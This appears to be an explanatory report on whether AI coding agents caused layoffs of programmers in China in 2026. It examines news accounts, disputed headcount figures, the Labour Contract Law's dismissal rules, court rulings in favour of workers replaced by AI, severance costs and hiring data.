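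One of the nine was Liu, a 26-year-old contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou. Her employer ordered staff to use AI tools, including the agent OpenClaw, and began firing contractors in March. It also started to hire fewer graduates. Liu thought OpenClaw could completely replace most people's tasks, and that once workers had written all their workflows into it, "they can basically be fired". Her account is better evidence of displacement than anything AP reports about Beijing, because the cuts followed the introduction of a specific tool. But Liu did not know how many contractors the company had fired, and Reuters had no explanation from her employer.

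A company can save wages without formal layoffs by dropping contractors and hiring fewer graduates. Contractors usually work for another firm, so their departure may not show up in the company's headcount, and graduates it never hires are not recorded anywhere. If AI affected Chinese programmers mostly in these two ways, official layoff figures would miss most of the effect.

Technology companies were already pushing out contractors before AI agents, however. Caixin (2025) reported in November that as the industry slowed, large technology companies kept outsourced staff idle on minimal pay until they resigned, a practice known as "soft dismissal". The companies had been using more outsourced workers to save money, and such workers are cheap to drop. So part of what Liu saw in March might have happened without OpenClaw.

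Reuters also spoke to a data engineer at a large technology company whose manager began ranking employees in March by how many tokens they used. The company planned to link the ranking to performance reviews and promotions. "It is relatively forced," the engineer said, adding that the feeling of getting closer to being replaced would not go away. Reuters points out that token counts are a bad measure of productivity. A programmer whose agent fails four times uses more tokens than one whose agent succeeds on the first try. Still, the ranking shows how hard some managers were pushing AI before they had evidence that it helped, which makes it more believable that others cut jobs without such evidence.

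Reuters' sources expected slow change at the biggest companies. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division said that AI-driven staff cuts had begun in parts of the company and would probably continue gradually, partly through unfilled vacancies, without a single mass layoff. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. A senior manager at a large financial technology company said that private firms would have to tolerate some inefficiency to avoid causing "social instability". Shujing He, the Plenum analyst whom AP also interviewed, expected large companies to hire less but to be careful about layoffs.

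The same manager made the broadest claim in the story, that every big Chinese technology firm was restructuring and that AI had largely replaced marketing and front-end jobs. Front-end programmers build the parts of a website or app that users see. The claim may be true of the manager's own employer, but an employee of one company has limited knowledge of the others. It is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of gradual change, because a company that had already replaced most of its front-end programmers would have made large cuts.

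The most concrete case in the story comes from outside programming. Ayase, a 22-year-old producer of micro dramas, which are cheap series made for phones, lost her job in February after her studio switched to AI-generated actors and sets. The production department had employed 30 to 40 people, but each group shrank to about 10, with only two people left for live-action filming. A single actor had cost thousands of yuan a day. Chan and Fu support this account with Chinese media reports that the number of live-action series fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The tool, the abandoned tasks, the cost saving and the fall in jobs are all evidence that AI caused these cuts, but no comparable evidence exists for Fei's employer.

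These nine interviews cannot show how common such cuts were. Reuters does not explain how it chose the workers, it describes only five of them, and several withheld their names. The interviews are persuasive because people at different firms described similar methods.

Chinese companies have long usually called layoffs *youhua*, or "optimisation". In *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'*, Chen (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post that by late June the word had taken on a new meaning, because workers now wondered not only whether they were performing well but also whether AI could do their jobs. The term suits employers because it doesn't give a reason for the layoffs. A manager can use it for a closed project, a budget cut or a team that AI has made redundant.

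Chen's main example of how quickly rumours spread in these conditions is the food delivery company Meituan. In late May, screenshots on Chinese social media claimed that it would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June and make deep cuts in other departments. Meituan quickly denied the claim, which is good reason to doubt the figure of one half but doesn't rule out smaller cuts. Chen found that employees described a quieter reduction that had been going on for months, and internal sources and recruiters said that technology companies "from Baidu to Xiaomi" had been trimming their teams. These accounts establish that companies were cutting jobs, but they don't explain why.

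### Does a cut of about 160 fit the pattern?

The Beijing layoff looks different from most of what Reuters described. The company laid off about 160 people at once, and Fei, at least, was not a new graduate. Chinese law requires a special procedure for cuts of 20 people or more, so an employer that wanted to avoid attention would have had reason to spread the layoffs over several months.

Company size could explain some of the difference. The 160 layoffs could be a quiet trim of about 0.3% of the staff at a company with 50,000 employees, or a 40% cut at one with 400, which would look more like an attempt to save the company or the closure of a business.

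The speed of the layoffs is more informative. A company that reduced staff as agents saved a few hours here and there would tend to leave vacancies open and let contracts lapse, much as the Alibaba engineer described. A sudden cut of 160 suggests a decision made at the top, such as a budget target, a cancelled product or a bet on what AI would soon be able to do. This is modest evidence against the idea that agents had already taken over the work. It does not help much in choosing among the other explanations, because a company can make any of those decisions suddenly.

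Not every large Chinese company cut gradually. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, began its largest layoffs in years in late 2025, according to several employees cited in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Dec. 1)* (2025). The cuts took 10% to 25% of staff in various business lines and nearly 30% in some departments. Asia Times linked layoffs at Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo to weakening core businesses and uneven growth in AI. On that account, Baidu's older business was earning less and its AI business was not yet making up the difference, which is a different reason for layoffs from AI doing the work of the people who left.

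### Where the figure of 130,000 comes from

In July 2026 a claim began to circulate that five Chinese internet companies had shed more than 130,000 workers in 18 months as they adopted AI. It reached many readers through IANS's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (1.3 lakh is 130,000). IANS was summarising an article in the Daily Mirror, a Sri Lankan newspaper, and had not counted the jobs itself. It returned to the subject a month later in *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

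The OECD monitor's entry on the AP story also went further than AP did, recording the claim as a case of harm. The AI-generated text of the entry, *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption*, describes the losses as "primarily due to rapid AI adoption and automation". The figure now appears in a newspaper, on a news agency's site and in a database connected with an international organisation, but all three versions go back to the same article.

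The five companies are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu. According to the IANS summary, Alibaba's staff fell from about 194,000 to 128,000, Baidu cut nearly 10,000 jobs, and the online retailer JD.com, which is not one of the five, plans to cut about 12,000. The reductions at Alibaba and Baidu add up to about 76,000. The remaining 54,000 or so would have to come from Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan, but the summary gives no headcount for any of them.

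Alibaba's headcount fell 34% during 2025, from 194,320 to 128,197, but this had little to do with AI. Most of the reduction appeared in the first quarter, after Alibaba sold the supermarket operator Sun Art, according to a news report reposted by Ubirata Online. Alibaba also gave up its stake in the department store chain Intime around that time. When a company sells a business, the workers there no longer count as its employees, but they may keep their jobs under the new owner.

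Alibaba's headcount rose after the sales. The company had 123,711 staff at the end of June 2025 and added nearly 4,500 in the second half of the year. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, had said in March 2025 that headcount had reached its lowest point after falling for 12 quarters and that the company would start hiring again, according to Fidelity's *Alibaba says to restart hiring*, a reprint of a Reuters story.

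The Baidu figure seems to come from the wrong years. Baidu had 35,900 employees at the end of 2024, about 9,600 (21.1%) fewer than at its peak in 2021. That drop matches "nearly 10,000", but it happened before the 18 months in question began. In 2025, Baidu's workforce shrank by nearly 7%, or roughly 2,500 people, according to PulseAugur's *China's tech giants quietly cut jobs amid AI pivot and economic pressures*, an AI-written summary of an article by Kinling Lo in the magazine Rest of World. Experts cited in the summary named the slowing economy and weak consumer demand as the main causes of the industry's cuts.

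The JD.com figure may be even older. Osawa and Zhang's *Deep Cuts Planned at China's JD.com*, published by the technology site The Information in April 2019, reported that the company could cut up to 8% of its staff, or more than 12,000 jobs. Fortune (2019) described those plans as an attempt to stem losses and reassure investors. The 2026 claim has the same number and also refers to planned cuts. Someone may have mistaken an old story for a new one, though JD.com could also have made a similar plan twice.

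| Company | Period | Change in employees | Main reason, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | March 2022 to December 2024 | 254,941 to 194,320 (−24%) | Began during a regulatory crackdown |
| Alibaba | December 2024 to December 2025 | 194,320 to 128,197 (−34%) | Sale of Sun Art |
| Alibaba | June to December 2025 | 123,711 to 128,197 (+4%) | Renewed hiring |
| Tencent | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | 105,417 to 110,558 (+5%) | Not stated |
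| Baidu | End of 2021 to end of 2024 | About 45,500 to 35,900 (−21%) | Industry slowdown |
| Baidu | 2025 | About −2,500 (−7%) | Weak core business, according to Asia Times |

Chinese technology companies can make very large layoffs for reasons other than AI. Coding agents could not have caused much of the fall in Alibaba's workforce between 2022 and 2024, for example. TechCentral (2022) reported that in March 2022 Alibaba and Tencent were preparing to cut tens of thousands of jobs between them in response to the government's crackdown on internet companies. One source expected Alibaba alone to lose about 39,000 people.

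The Daily Mirror article, as quoted by IANS, also argues that AI is to blame because companies used to cut staff to survive but were now doing it while profits grew. This does not fit the companies it lists very well, since Alibaba's profit fell 67% in the last three months of 2025 and Meituan reported a quarterly loss late that year.

These corrections don't show that layoffs were rare. A company that dismisses 5,000 people and hires 6,000 reports growth of 1,000, and the 5,000 may be programmers whose work AI now does. Headcounts also leave out most contractors, who were cut first, by Liu's account. The latest figures in the table are for December 2025, before OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and before the dismissals of spring and early summer 2026. Chan and Fu's more careful statement, that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs "partly due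 to AI", may well be right, but if their total includes the fall in Alibaba's headcount, much of it reflects the sale of shops.

### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

Research on whole occupations could in principle show whether AI caused job cuts, which individual cases cannot. The best study would follow similar companies before and after they adopted coding agents, comparing programmers with colleagues whose work AI could not do and adjusting for each company's sales. Few such studies cover Chinese employers, and the available figures are much cruder.

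The recruitment site Zhaopin found that demand for editors fell by 29% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Caixin digest. Demand fell by 23% for customer service and 21% for visual design. Generative AI is good at parts of all three jobs, so it may have contributed to the declines. But companies also spend less on publicity and design when business is slow, and the digest gives no figure for occupations that AI hardly affects, which would help to separate the two causes.

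Some evidence from outside China links AI to job growth rather than cuts. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reported in July 2026 that companies which adopted AI intensively had increased their workforce by 10%. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies have more money to spend on new tools and would probably have hired anyway. Programmers at these companies could also have lost jobs even as the total workforce grew.

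National unemployment figures are too coarse to show whether AI caused the cuts. Even if all 130,000 supposed job losses had been real, they would have amounted to less than 0.02% of the jobs in China. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 was already 17.3% in October 2025, before the AI agents of 2026 arrived, so a high rate now is not by itself evidence of AI's effect.

The most cited figure in this debate is an estimate by the American bank Citi that AI puts 9.6% of Chinese jobs, or roughly 70 million, at high risk of displacement. The share is 13.6% for workers in their twenties. Reuters reported the estimate in its June story, and IANS repeated it beside the claim of 130,000 lost jobs, where readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of how many people will be out of work.

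The estimate of about 70 million high-risk jobs is based on how vulnerable jobs are to AI, and it includes people who are still employed and may remain so. Neither Reuters nor IANS gives a date by which the jobs would go, or the chance that a high-risk job will disappear. If one in ten did, about 7 million jobs would be lost, and if half did, 35 million would be.

In programming, more jobs can be at risk than are lost. All 100 members of the team in the earlier example might have jobs at high risk, yet the team would still need 73 of them to produce the same amount of software. Citi's estimate is a reason to expect more layoffs in exposed occupations, but it can't show whether AI caused a past layoff such as the one in Beijing.

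## Was a layoff like this lawful in China?

We can't judge whether the Beijing layoff was lawful, because the employer's reason, its procedure and the terms it offered are unpublished. A Chinese company can generally cut about 160 jobs at once, possibly even because it has adopted AI, if it gets each worker's agreement or follows a special procedure for large cuts. A company that dismissed people one by one because AI now did their work would probably lose a legal challenge, as four employers did in cases that Chinese authorities published between December 2025 and November 2026.

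The main statute is the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008. China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) gives the current text in Chinese and English. An employer may end a contract against the worker's will only on grounds listed in the law, which do not include a wish to lower costs. A worker who objects must go to arbitration first, and either side can then take the dispute to court.

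### Three ways to end a contract

An employer that wants fewer staff has three main routes.

| Route | What the employer needs | Notice | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Article 36) | The worker's consent | As agreed | N, if the employer proposed it |
| Individual dismissal (Article 40) | A major change in objective circumstances, a contract that can no longer be performed, and failed talks about changing it | 30 days, or an extra month's wage | N with notice, N+1 without |
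| Collective layoff (Article 41) | A business ground listed in the law, and the special procedure | 30 days, to the union or all staff | N |

N is the usual shorthand for statutory severance, roughly one month's wage for each year of service. N+1 adds a month.

Agreement is the simplest route because the employer needs no reason. The worker may refuse, or hold out for more than N. If the worker proposed ending the contract, the law requires no severance, so a programmer who signs a resignation letter instead of a termination agreement can lose the whole sum.

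Article 40 also covers illness and incompetence, but employers who replace workers with AI usually cite a major change in objective circumstances. The employer has to prove every part of the ground it cites. A change in business conditions isn't enough to justify a dismissal if the worker could still do the job, or if the employer didn't discuss another post with them first.

Under Article 42, an employer can't use either kind of dismissal against a woman who is pregnant or nursing, a worker on medical leave, or a worker with 15 years' service who is less than five years from retirement. These workers can still leave by agreement.

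Companies can also let fixed-term contracts expire or, as Taylor Wessing's *Checklist for Reducing Staff in China due to Restructuring* (2021) notes, dissolve the business that employs the workers. Both normally cost N as well. Letting contracts expire works less well with longer-serving staff, because a worker who has served ten years or completed two fixed terms can generally insist on an open-ended contract.

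### What a collective layoff requires

Article 41 applies when an employer needs to cut 20 or more people, or a smaller number that makes up at least 10% of its staff. A cut of 160 is far above the first threshold, so the size of Fei's company doesn't matter here, provided that a single employer dismissed them all in one layoff. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The employer establishes one of four grounds. These are restructuring under the bankruptcy law; serious difficulties in production or operations; a change of product, a major technological innovation or a change in the way the business operates; and any other major change in objective economic circumstances that makes the contracts impossible to perform.
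2. At least 30 days before the cuts, it explains the situation to the trade union or to all staff.
3. It listens to their opinions. The union has no veto, but layoff rules from 1995, in a translation by CBL Translations, require the employer to consider reasonable opinions thoroughly, and let the union demand that it reconsider an unlawful layoff.
4. It reports its plan to the local labour office.
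5. It chooses who will go. It must give priority to keeping people with open-ended or long fixed-term contracts, and people who are the only earner in a family with children or elderly relatives to support.
6. It dismisses the others and pays them N.
7. If it hires again within six months, it tells the people it laid off and takes them ahead of equally suitable applicants.

The last rule would matter to a company that had cut programmers too early. If its AI agents turned out after three months to need more supervision than expected, the company would have to contact the people it had dismissed before hiring cheaper graduates.

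Reuters wrote, in the June story that The Daily Herald reprinted, that companies must seek government approval for job cuts above 10% of their workforce, but the statute does not require approval. Under the Chinese text, reproduced in CECC's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China*, an employer may cut staff once it has made a "report" (报告) to the labour office. Reuters also left out the 20-person threshold, which covers far more cuts at large companies. A labour office may still have a good deal of influence in practice, since an employer would be unwise to ignore its objections and the 1995 rules let provinces add their own requirements. A manager might reasonably describe that as seeking approval.

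The consequences of skipping the report are less clear. The law firm Guantao studied 175 layoff disputes from 2014 to 2017 in Beijing and five other provinces and cities. Its report, *六省市经济性裁员案调研报告*, lists as disputed whether an unreported layoff is unlawful and whether an employer can lay people off first and report afterwards. It recommends that the law answer both questions explicitly. Guantao also asks whether people who leave by agreement count towards the size of the layoff. If 150 of the 160 had signed agreements, Fei's employer could argue that it had dismissed only ten people and did not need to follow the special procedure.

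AP's account is also hard to reconcile with the 30-day rule. Fei lost his job two weeks after his boss asked him about AI. If the employer followed Article 41 and the two weeks ended on his last day at work, the union or the whole staff must have heard about the cuts at least 16 days before the boss asked his question. Fei would probably have known about them by then, but AP mentions no announcement. Perhaps the two weeks ended when the company told Fei about the layoff, and his last day came later. Alternatively, the company may have got him to sign an agreement, paid him a month's wage in place of notice, or broken the rules.

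### Three workers who won

All three of the best-known Chinese cases on AI and dismissal began when an employer cited a major change in objective circumstances.

Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated, AI-led collection and abolished its navigation products department, including his post. It dismissed him on 26 December 2024. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, and the company then lost in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's human resources bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten model cases for the year.

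The panel relied on 2024 guidance from Beijing's high court and arbitration commission. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) sets out the test. After the parties sign the contract, an event that neither could have foreseen must make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so expensive that carrying on would be plainly unfair. Typical examples are natural disasters, and changes in law or policy that force a company to move, stop production or make something else. The panel held that the company had chosen to adopt AI in order to compete, and had tried to shift the ordinary risk of technological change onto Liu. The company also failed to prove that it had discussed a different job with him.

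The company had to pay Liu compensation for unlawful dismissal, which is twice the statutory severance. Liu had worked there for just under 15 and a half years, for which severance is normally 15.5 months' wages, so the compensation would be 31 months' wages.

Zhou, who was 35, supervised quality checks on an AI model's answers at a technology company in Hangzhou. He had joined in November 2022 on 25,000 yuan a month. In early 2025 the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, he learned only during the arbitration that the company's reason was that AI could now do his checks. Zhou won at arbitration, in the district court and on appeal.

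The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which heard the appeal, published the case on 28 April 2026. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) quotes the court's statement that the company's reasons were not "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". The company also had not shown that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform. The court held that a post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. According to CGTN (2026), the court encouraged companies to train people for more skilled work before moving them to other jobs at the same level.

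The sums in Zhou's case are hard to reconcile. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company offered him 311,695 yuan when it ended his contract and that he wanted more, while Sixth Tone reports an award of just over 260,000 yuan. With less than three years' service and a salary of 25,000 yuan a month, he could have claimed at most 150,000 yuan under the formula for unlawful dismissal. Both figures probably include other payments, such as bonuses or unpaid wages. Sixth Tone mentions compensation for "related losses" without explaining them.

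The third worker, Wei, had been a graphic designer at a technology company in Guangzhou for more than three years when it reorganised and abolished his post, arguing that AI could do the work. It also created new posts for designers who would handle whole projects. The company paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. It later claimed to have offered him one of the new posts orally, but could not prove it. A district court ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld that ruling, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026). The court made the case public in June 2026. Sixth Tone had already described a similar 2024 ruling for a Guangzhou designer replaced by image generators such as Midjourney, and the two reports may concern the same dispute.

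### Why adopting AI was not a "major change"

The rulings are based largely on the idea that a company controls its own choice of technology. It can decide not to install an AI system, or to install it more slowly, whereas an earthquake or a government order can make a job impossible whatever the employer wants.

The reasoning is weaker on foreseeability. When Liu signed his contract in 2009, hardly anyone could have predicted that AI would be collecting map data 15 years later. But according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026), the appeal court held that any company is exposed to changes in markets and technology and should expect them. By that reasoning, almost no new technology could count as unforeseeable, however sudden.

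Chen Shiyuan, the judge who explained Wei's case, left more room for employers. She said courts must judge AI replacement case by case, considering whether AI's takeover of that job in that industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. An employer would also have to show that the old job's work had permanently disappeared and that neither training nor a transfer could have preserved the contract. Wei's employer failed because it still needed designers.

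A company that replaced programmers with coding agents would have the same difficulty. In the earlier example, agents let 73 programmers do the work of 100. Plenty of programming would remain, so the company would find it hard to argue that any one of the 100 contracts had become impossible to perform. An employer can save labor with AI and still have no ground under Article 40 for dismissing a particular person.

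All three employers also failed to properly offer other work, and would probably have lost on that point alone. The rulings are therefore a less certain guide to how courts would treat an employer that adopted AI, offered retraining and a similar wage, and still could not reach agreement. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told Sixth Tone that she expects courts to examine how the employer tried to negotiate with, train and reassign the worker, as well as the change in circumstances.

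A later ruling suggests that she is right. In November 2026 a court in Yantai, a city in eastern China, published the case of Kang, a cashier whose employer had abolished the post in 2024 after upgrading its finance software. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a report on a local news site, describes three faults that the court found:

- The company's documents explained how it had decided to reorganise, but did not prove that the new system had directly and necessarily eliminated Kang's post. Other people in the finance department were still at work.
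- It had rated Kang unsuitable for its vacant posts before the talks began, and said during them that it would not pursue a transfer.
- Its own trade union had objected in writing that it had not consulted Kang in advance.

Kang received 78,000 yuan on top of what the company had already paid. The demand for proof of cause was not part of the earlier cases. If other courts adopt it, an employer that blames AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway could lose before the judge considers whether AI is a valid ground.

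The Supreme People's Court has not settled the question nationally. On 7 September 2026 it issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, in 24 articles. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes rules on copied faces and voices, unfair pricing by algorithms and false information. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) adds copyright and accidents involving self-driving cars. Neither report mentions dismissals. The court's guidance and the government's October 2026 guidelines both came after the Beijing layoff.

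### Could AI justify a collective layoff?

News reports often described the rulings too broadly. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, said judges had repeatedly found that replacing workers with AI "does not justify mass layoffs". But each case concerned one worker whose employer had relied on Article 40. Liu's whole department had closed, but the panel decided only whether his dismissal met the test for individuals. None of the rulings decided whether AI can justify a layoff under Article 41.

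The wording of the law suggests that replacing workers with AI can justify a collective layoff, because major technological innovation is one of the permitted grounds. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, made this argument to the Workers' Daily reporter 周 (2026), in *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？*. In his view, replacing posts with AI is by nature a major technological innovation. He reads such innovation as an example of the "objective economic circumstances" in Article 41, which allow a collective layoff, rather than the "objective circumstances" in Article 40, which allow an employer to dismiss an individual on notice.

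Judge Chen's explanation of Wei's case supports the same conclusion, because she said that "objective circumstances" exclude the situations listed as grounds for economic layoffs. The more firmly courts place AI among those situations, the harder it is for an employer to dismiss one worker because of it, and the easier it is to argue for dismissing 160. Taylor Wessing, writing about Liu's case, also named agreement and Article 41 as the lawful ways for an employer that needs to cut jobs to do so.

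Article 41 would also suit the effects of coding agents better because its technology ground doesn't require the contracts to have become impossible to perform, or the company to be in trouble. An employer needs to show that it introduced a major innovation, changed contracts where it could, and still had too many people. A profitable company whose agents saved a quarter of its programmers' time might be able to show this.

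It would still face at least three difficulties. The law does not define "major", so a company that had only bought subscriptions to a coding agent would have a weaker case than one that had reorganized all its work around agents. The employer must also try to change contracts before laying anyone off, for example by moving programmers to testing or customer support, and employers have repeatedly lost cases on that point. Finally, a company acting on what AI might do "soon" would have little evidence to offer if a court asked for the kind of proof that Kang's employer could not supply.

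Few employers seem to have tested the argument. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, told 周 that the law leaves room to treat AI replacement as a major technological innovation or a change in operations, but that few cases exist because the standard is unclear, the procedure is strict and the cost is high. Yu also said the firm had begun to see disputes over layoffs caused by new technology in about early 2025. Most employers have the easier option of offering people enough money to agree to leave.

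Cities and courts publish model cases to show how they want similar disputes decided, but these cases do not bind courts as precedents do in England or the United States. The Hangzhou court also went further than its decision in a separate statement, quoted in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026), saying that companies cannot unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress. Taken literally, that would make the technology ground in Article 41 unusable. A judge hearing a collective case would have to follow the statute, though the statement suggests that the judge would not be eager to help the employer.

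### What it would cost

Suppose one of the dismissed programmers had worked for the company for eight years and earned 30,000 yuan a month. These figures are invented, as AP gives neither for Fei. Severance would be eight months' wages. If the dismissal was unlawful, Article 87 doubles it, an amount known as 2N.

| Payment | Months' wages | One programmer | 160 programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, for a collective layoff or an agreement at the legal minimum | 8 | 240,000 yuan | 38.4 million yuan |
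| N+1, for an individual dismissal without notice | 9 | 270,000 yuan | 43.2 million yuan |
| 2N, for unlawful dismissal | 16 | 480,000 yuan | 76.8 million yuan |

The law caps severance for high earners. If a worker's monthly wage is more than three times the local average for the previous year, severance is based on three times the average and counts no more than 12 years of service. A monthly wage of 30,000 yuan would exceed the limit only if Beijing's average were below 10,000 yuan. The average is probably higher, so the cap should not affect this programmer, but it could easily affect a better-paid one. If the local average were 12,000 yuan, someone earning 50,000 a month would have severance calculated on 36,000, and would receive 288,000 yuan for eight years' service instead of 400,000.

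The calculation uses the worker's average wage over the 12 months before dismissal, so agreeing to a pay cut can reduce later compensation. If this programmer had accepted a 40% cut like the one Zhou refused, and the company had dismissed him a year later, N would have fallen from 240,000 to 144,000 yuan.

An employer that loses in court usually pays only the difference between 2N and what it has already paid. In Wei's case, the court seems to have deducted his severance but not the extra month's pay. His 33,000 yuan in severance and the 35,000 awarded later come to about twice his N, and he also kept the 8,000 for the extra month. A programmer who had already received N+1 would get another 240,000 yuan if the court did the same, or 210,000 if it deducted the extra month too.

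A worker can ask for the job back instead of the money, and Article 48 then requires the employer to continue the contract if that is still possible. For a programmer whose team no longer exists, the employer would argue that continuing is impossible, and the worker would then get 2N.

These sums are not prohibitive for a company that expects to save a lot of money. The 160 programmers in the example would cost 4.8 million yuan a month in wages alone, so the savings would cover N after eight months and 2N after 16. A company convinced it would never need these people again might knowingly risk an unlawful dismissal, especially if it expected few of them to sue.

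### Is the law enforced?

Lawyers and labour scholars disagree about how much protection this gives workers, partly because some are assessing the law itself and others its enforcement. Guang Li, a Chinese employment law specialist at Taylor Wessing's Munich office, considers the law very protective, to some extent more so than German or US law. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, objects that the state lacks the capacity "or, frankly, the interest" to enforce its laws rigorously. Both spoke to the American broadcaster NPR for *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, a story carried by Michigan Public.

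Li's claim is easy to defend from the text of the law. In much of the United States, an employer can dismiss a programmer without giving a reason or paying severance. Friedman describes what happens when an employer ignores the law. He also points out that a government cannot push companies to lead the world in AI and then be shocked when they use it to replace workers. An official whose city depends on technology companies for growth may be reluctant to investigate one of them.

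Some evidence from the courts goes against Friedman. CBL Translations' *How to Conduct a Layoff in China Legally*, a guide for employers, warns that judges enforce the requirements aggressively and that employers lose more often than they win. Workers also seem willing to bring cases. Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, up 62% from the year before, according to court figures in Sixth Tone. Some of that rise must reflect more dismissals or unpaid wages, so it does not prove that workers are better protected.

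Neither source covers people who never complain. Those who sue tend to have good evidence and enough savings to wait, and the model cases are even less representative because officials published them to warn employers. The wins by Liu, Zhou, Wei and Kang are therefore very weak evidence of the average dismissed programmer's chances.

Under Article 85, the labour office can order an employer to pay severance it owes, and to add 50% to 100% of that sum if the employer misses the deadline. But a worker normally has to bring a claim to get the extra N for an unlawful dismissal. Suppose the company in the example had no valid ground for the layoff, paid all 160 people N+1, and 40 of them sued and won another 240,000 yuan each. The company would pay 52.8 million yuan in total, well below the 76.8 million it would owe if everyone claimed 2N.

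Friedman's doubts therefore seem most justified for workers who cannot or will not sue. Zhou won but did not get his job back, and at 35 he is older than many Chinese technology companies want. A 40-year-old programmer who needs work quickly has a strong reason to sign an agreement for N or N+1, even with a good case for 2N.

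## What happened to Fei and other laid-off programmers?

Fei was on a career break when AP published his story in August 2026. He was making short videos, which did not earn him a living, and had not decided what to do next. Nobody has reported what happened to the roughly 160 colleagues laid off with him. Chinese companies advertised more programming jobs in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the younger and more specialised programmers in the group probably had a fair chance of finding new jobs. A 40-year-old programmer had worse prospects, and most alternatives to programming paid less or offered no steady income.

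### Fei's career break

Fei's videos resemble a video diary and are about ordinary people's lives. He hopes they might help others, according to Chan and Fu. They do not report where he posts the videos, how many people watch them or what he is living on. Severance, if he received any, could pay for a break of several months.

Chan and Fu also do not mention any job applications. Fei may have chosen to rest, so his break is weak evidence that programmers could not find work. No later report covers whether he has gone back to programming.

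AP also interviewed the translator Du Qinchun and the scriptwriter Wang Zhicheng about adapting to AI, but neither was a programmer. Du works part-time in Chengdu, in southwestern China, and has been helping to train an AI model to translate. This has brought him more work for now, though there may eventually be less for him to do if the model learns well. Wang, 32, resigned after his company cut scriptwriters and set up a studio that makes picture books. He had used AI in his old job and found its scripts repetitive and often strange.

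Both men still do work close to their old trade, while Fei has left his, at least for now. Unlike Fei, Wang chose to leave his job. His studio is evidence that a displaced writer can start a business, but Chan and Fu do not give either man's income, so it is unclear whether Wang can live on it.

### Were companies still hiring programmers?

Zhaopin's figures for the first quarter of 2026, the best known on AI and hiring in China, leave out most programmers. They show falling demand for editors, customer service staff and visual designers. The full Caixin article that reports them, Sangdan and Tang's *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, also gives several increases for AI-related jobs but no figure for ordinary software development.

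Active advertisements for software engineers on a rival site, Boss Zhipin, rose 10.9% in the first four months of the year, according to Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026). Growth was much faster in AI work. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026) describes a rush after the release of OpenClaw to hire people who could work with AI agents. Li's *Smart tech reshaping hiring trends, workplace dynamics* (2026) reports that the networking and recruitment site Maimai counted jobs across the "new economy", meaning industries driven by technologies such as the internet and big data.

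| Jobs advertised | Site and period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Boss Zhipin, January–April | +10.9% | Caixin |
| AI engineers | Zhaopin, January–March | +17% | Sangdan and Tang |
| Jobs needing skill with large language models | Zhaopin, January–March | +73% | Sangdan and Tang |
| AI product managers | Zhaopin, January–March | +81% | Sangdan and Tang |
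| Jobs involving AI agents | Zhaopin, three weeks after Spring Festival | +455% | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| All new-economy jobs | Maimai, January–April | +22.6% | Li |

The 10.9% increase is good evidence against a collapse in programming jobs that spring, but some of it may reflect more employers using Boss Zhipin. The site had 5.9% more paying business customers in the year to September than in the year before, according to 凤凰网's *BOSS直聘：2026年第三季度营收24.16亿元* (2026). Counts of advertisements also don't measure hiring, and a company can dismiss experienced programmers while advertising for others with different skills. The count ended in April, before the wave of dismissals that many programmers dated to 30 June. Manufacturing and logistics jobs grew fastest on the site in the third quarter, and its results for that quarter included no new figure for software engineers.

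The Wire China (2026), an online magazine about the Chinese economy, reports gloomier figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which found that job advertisements in China were falling across occupations, whether or not AI could do the work. The two findings can both be true if software jobs did better than other occupations, or if Boss Zhipin was taking business from other sites.

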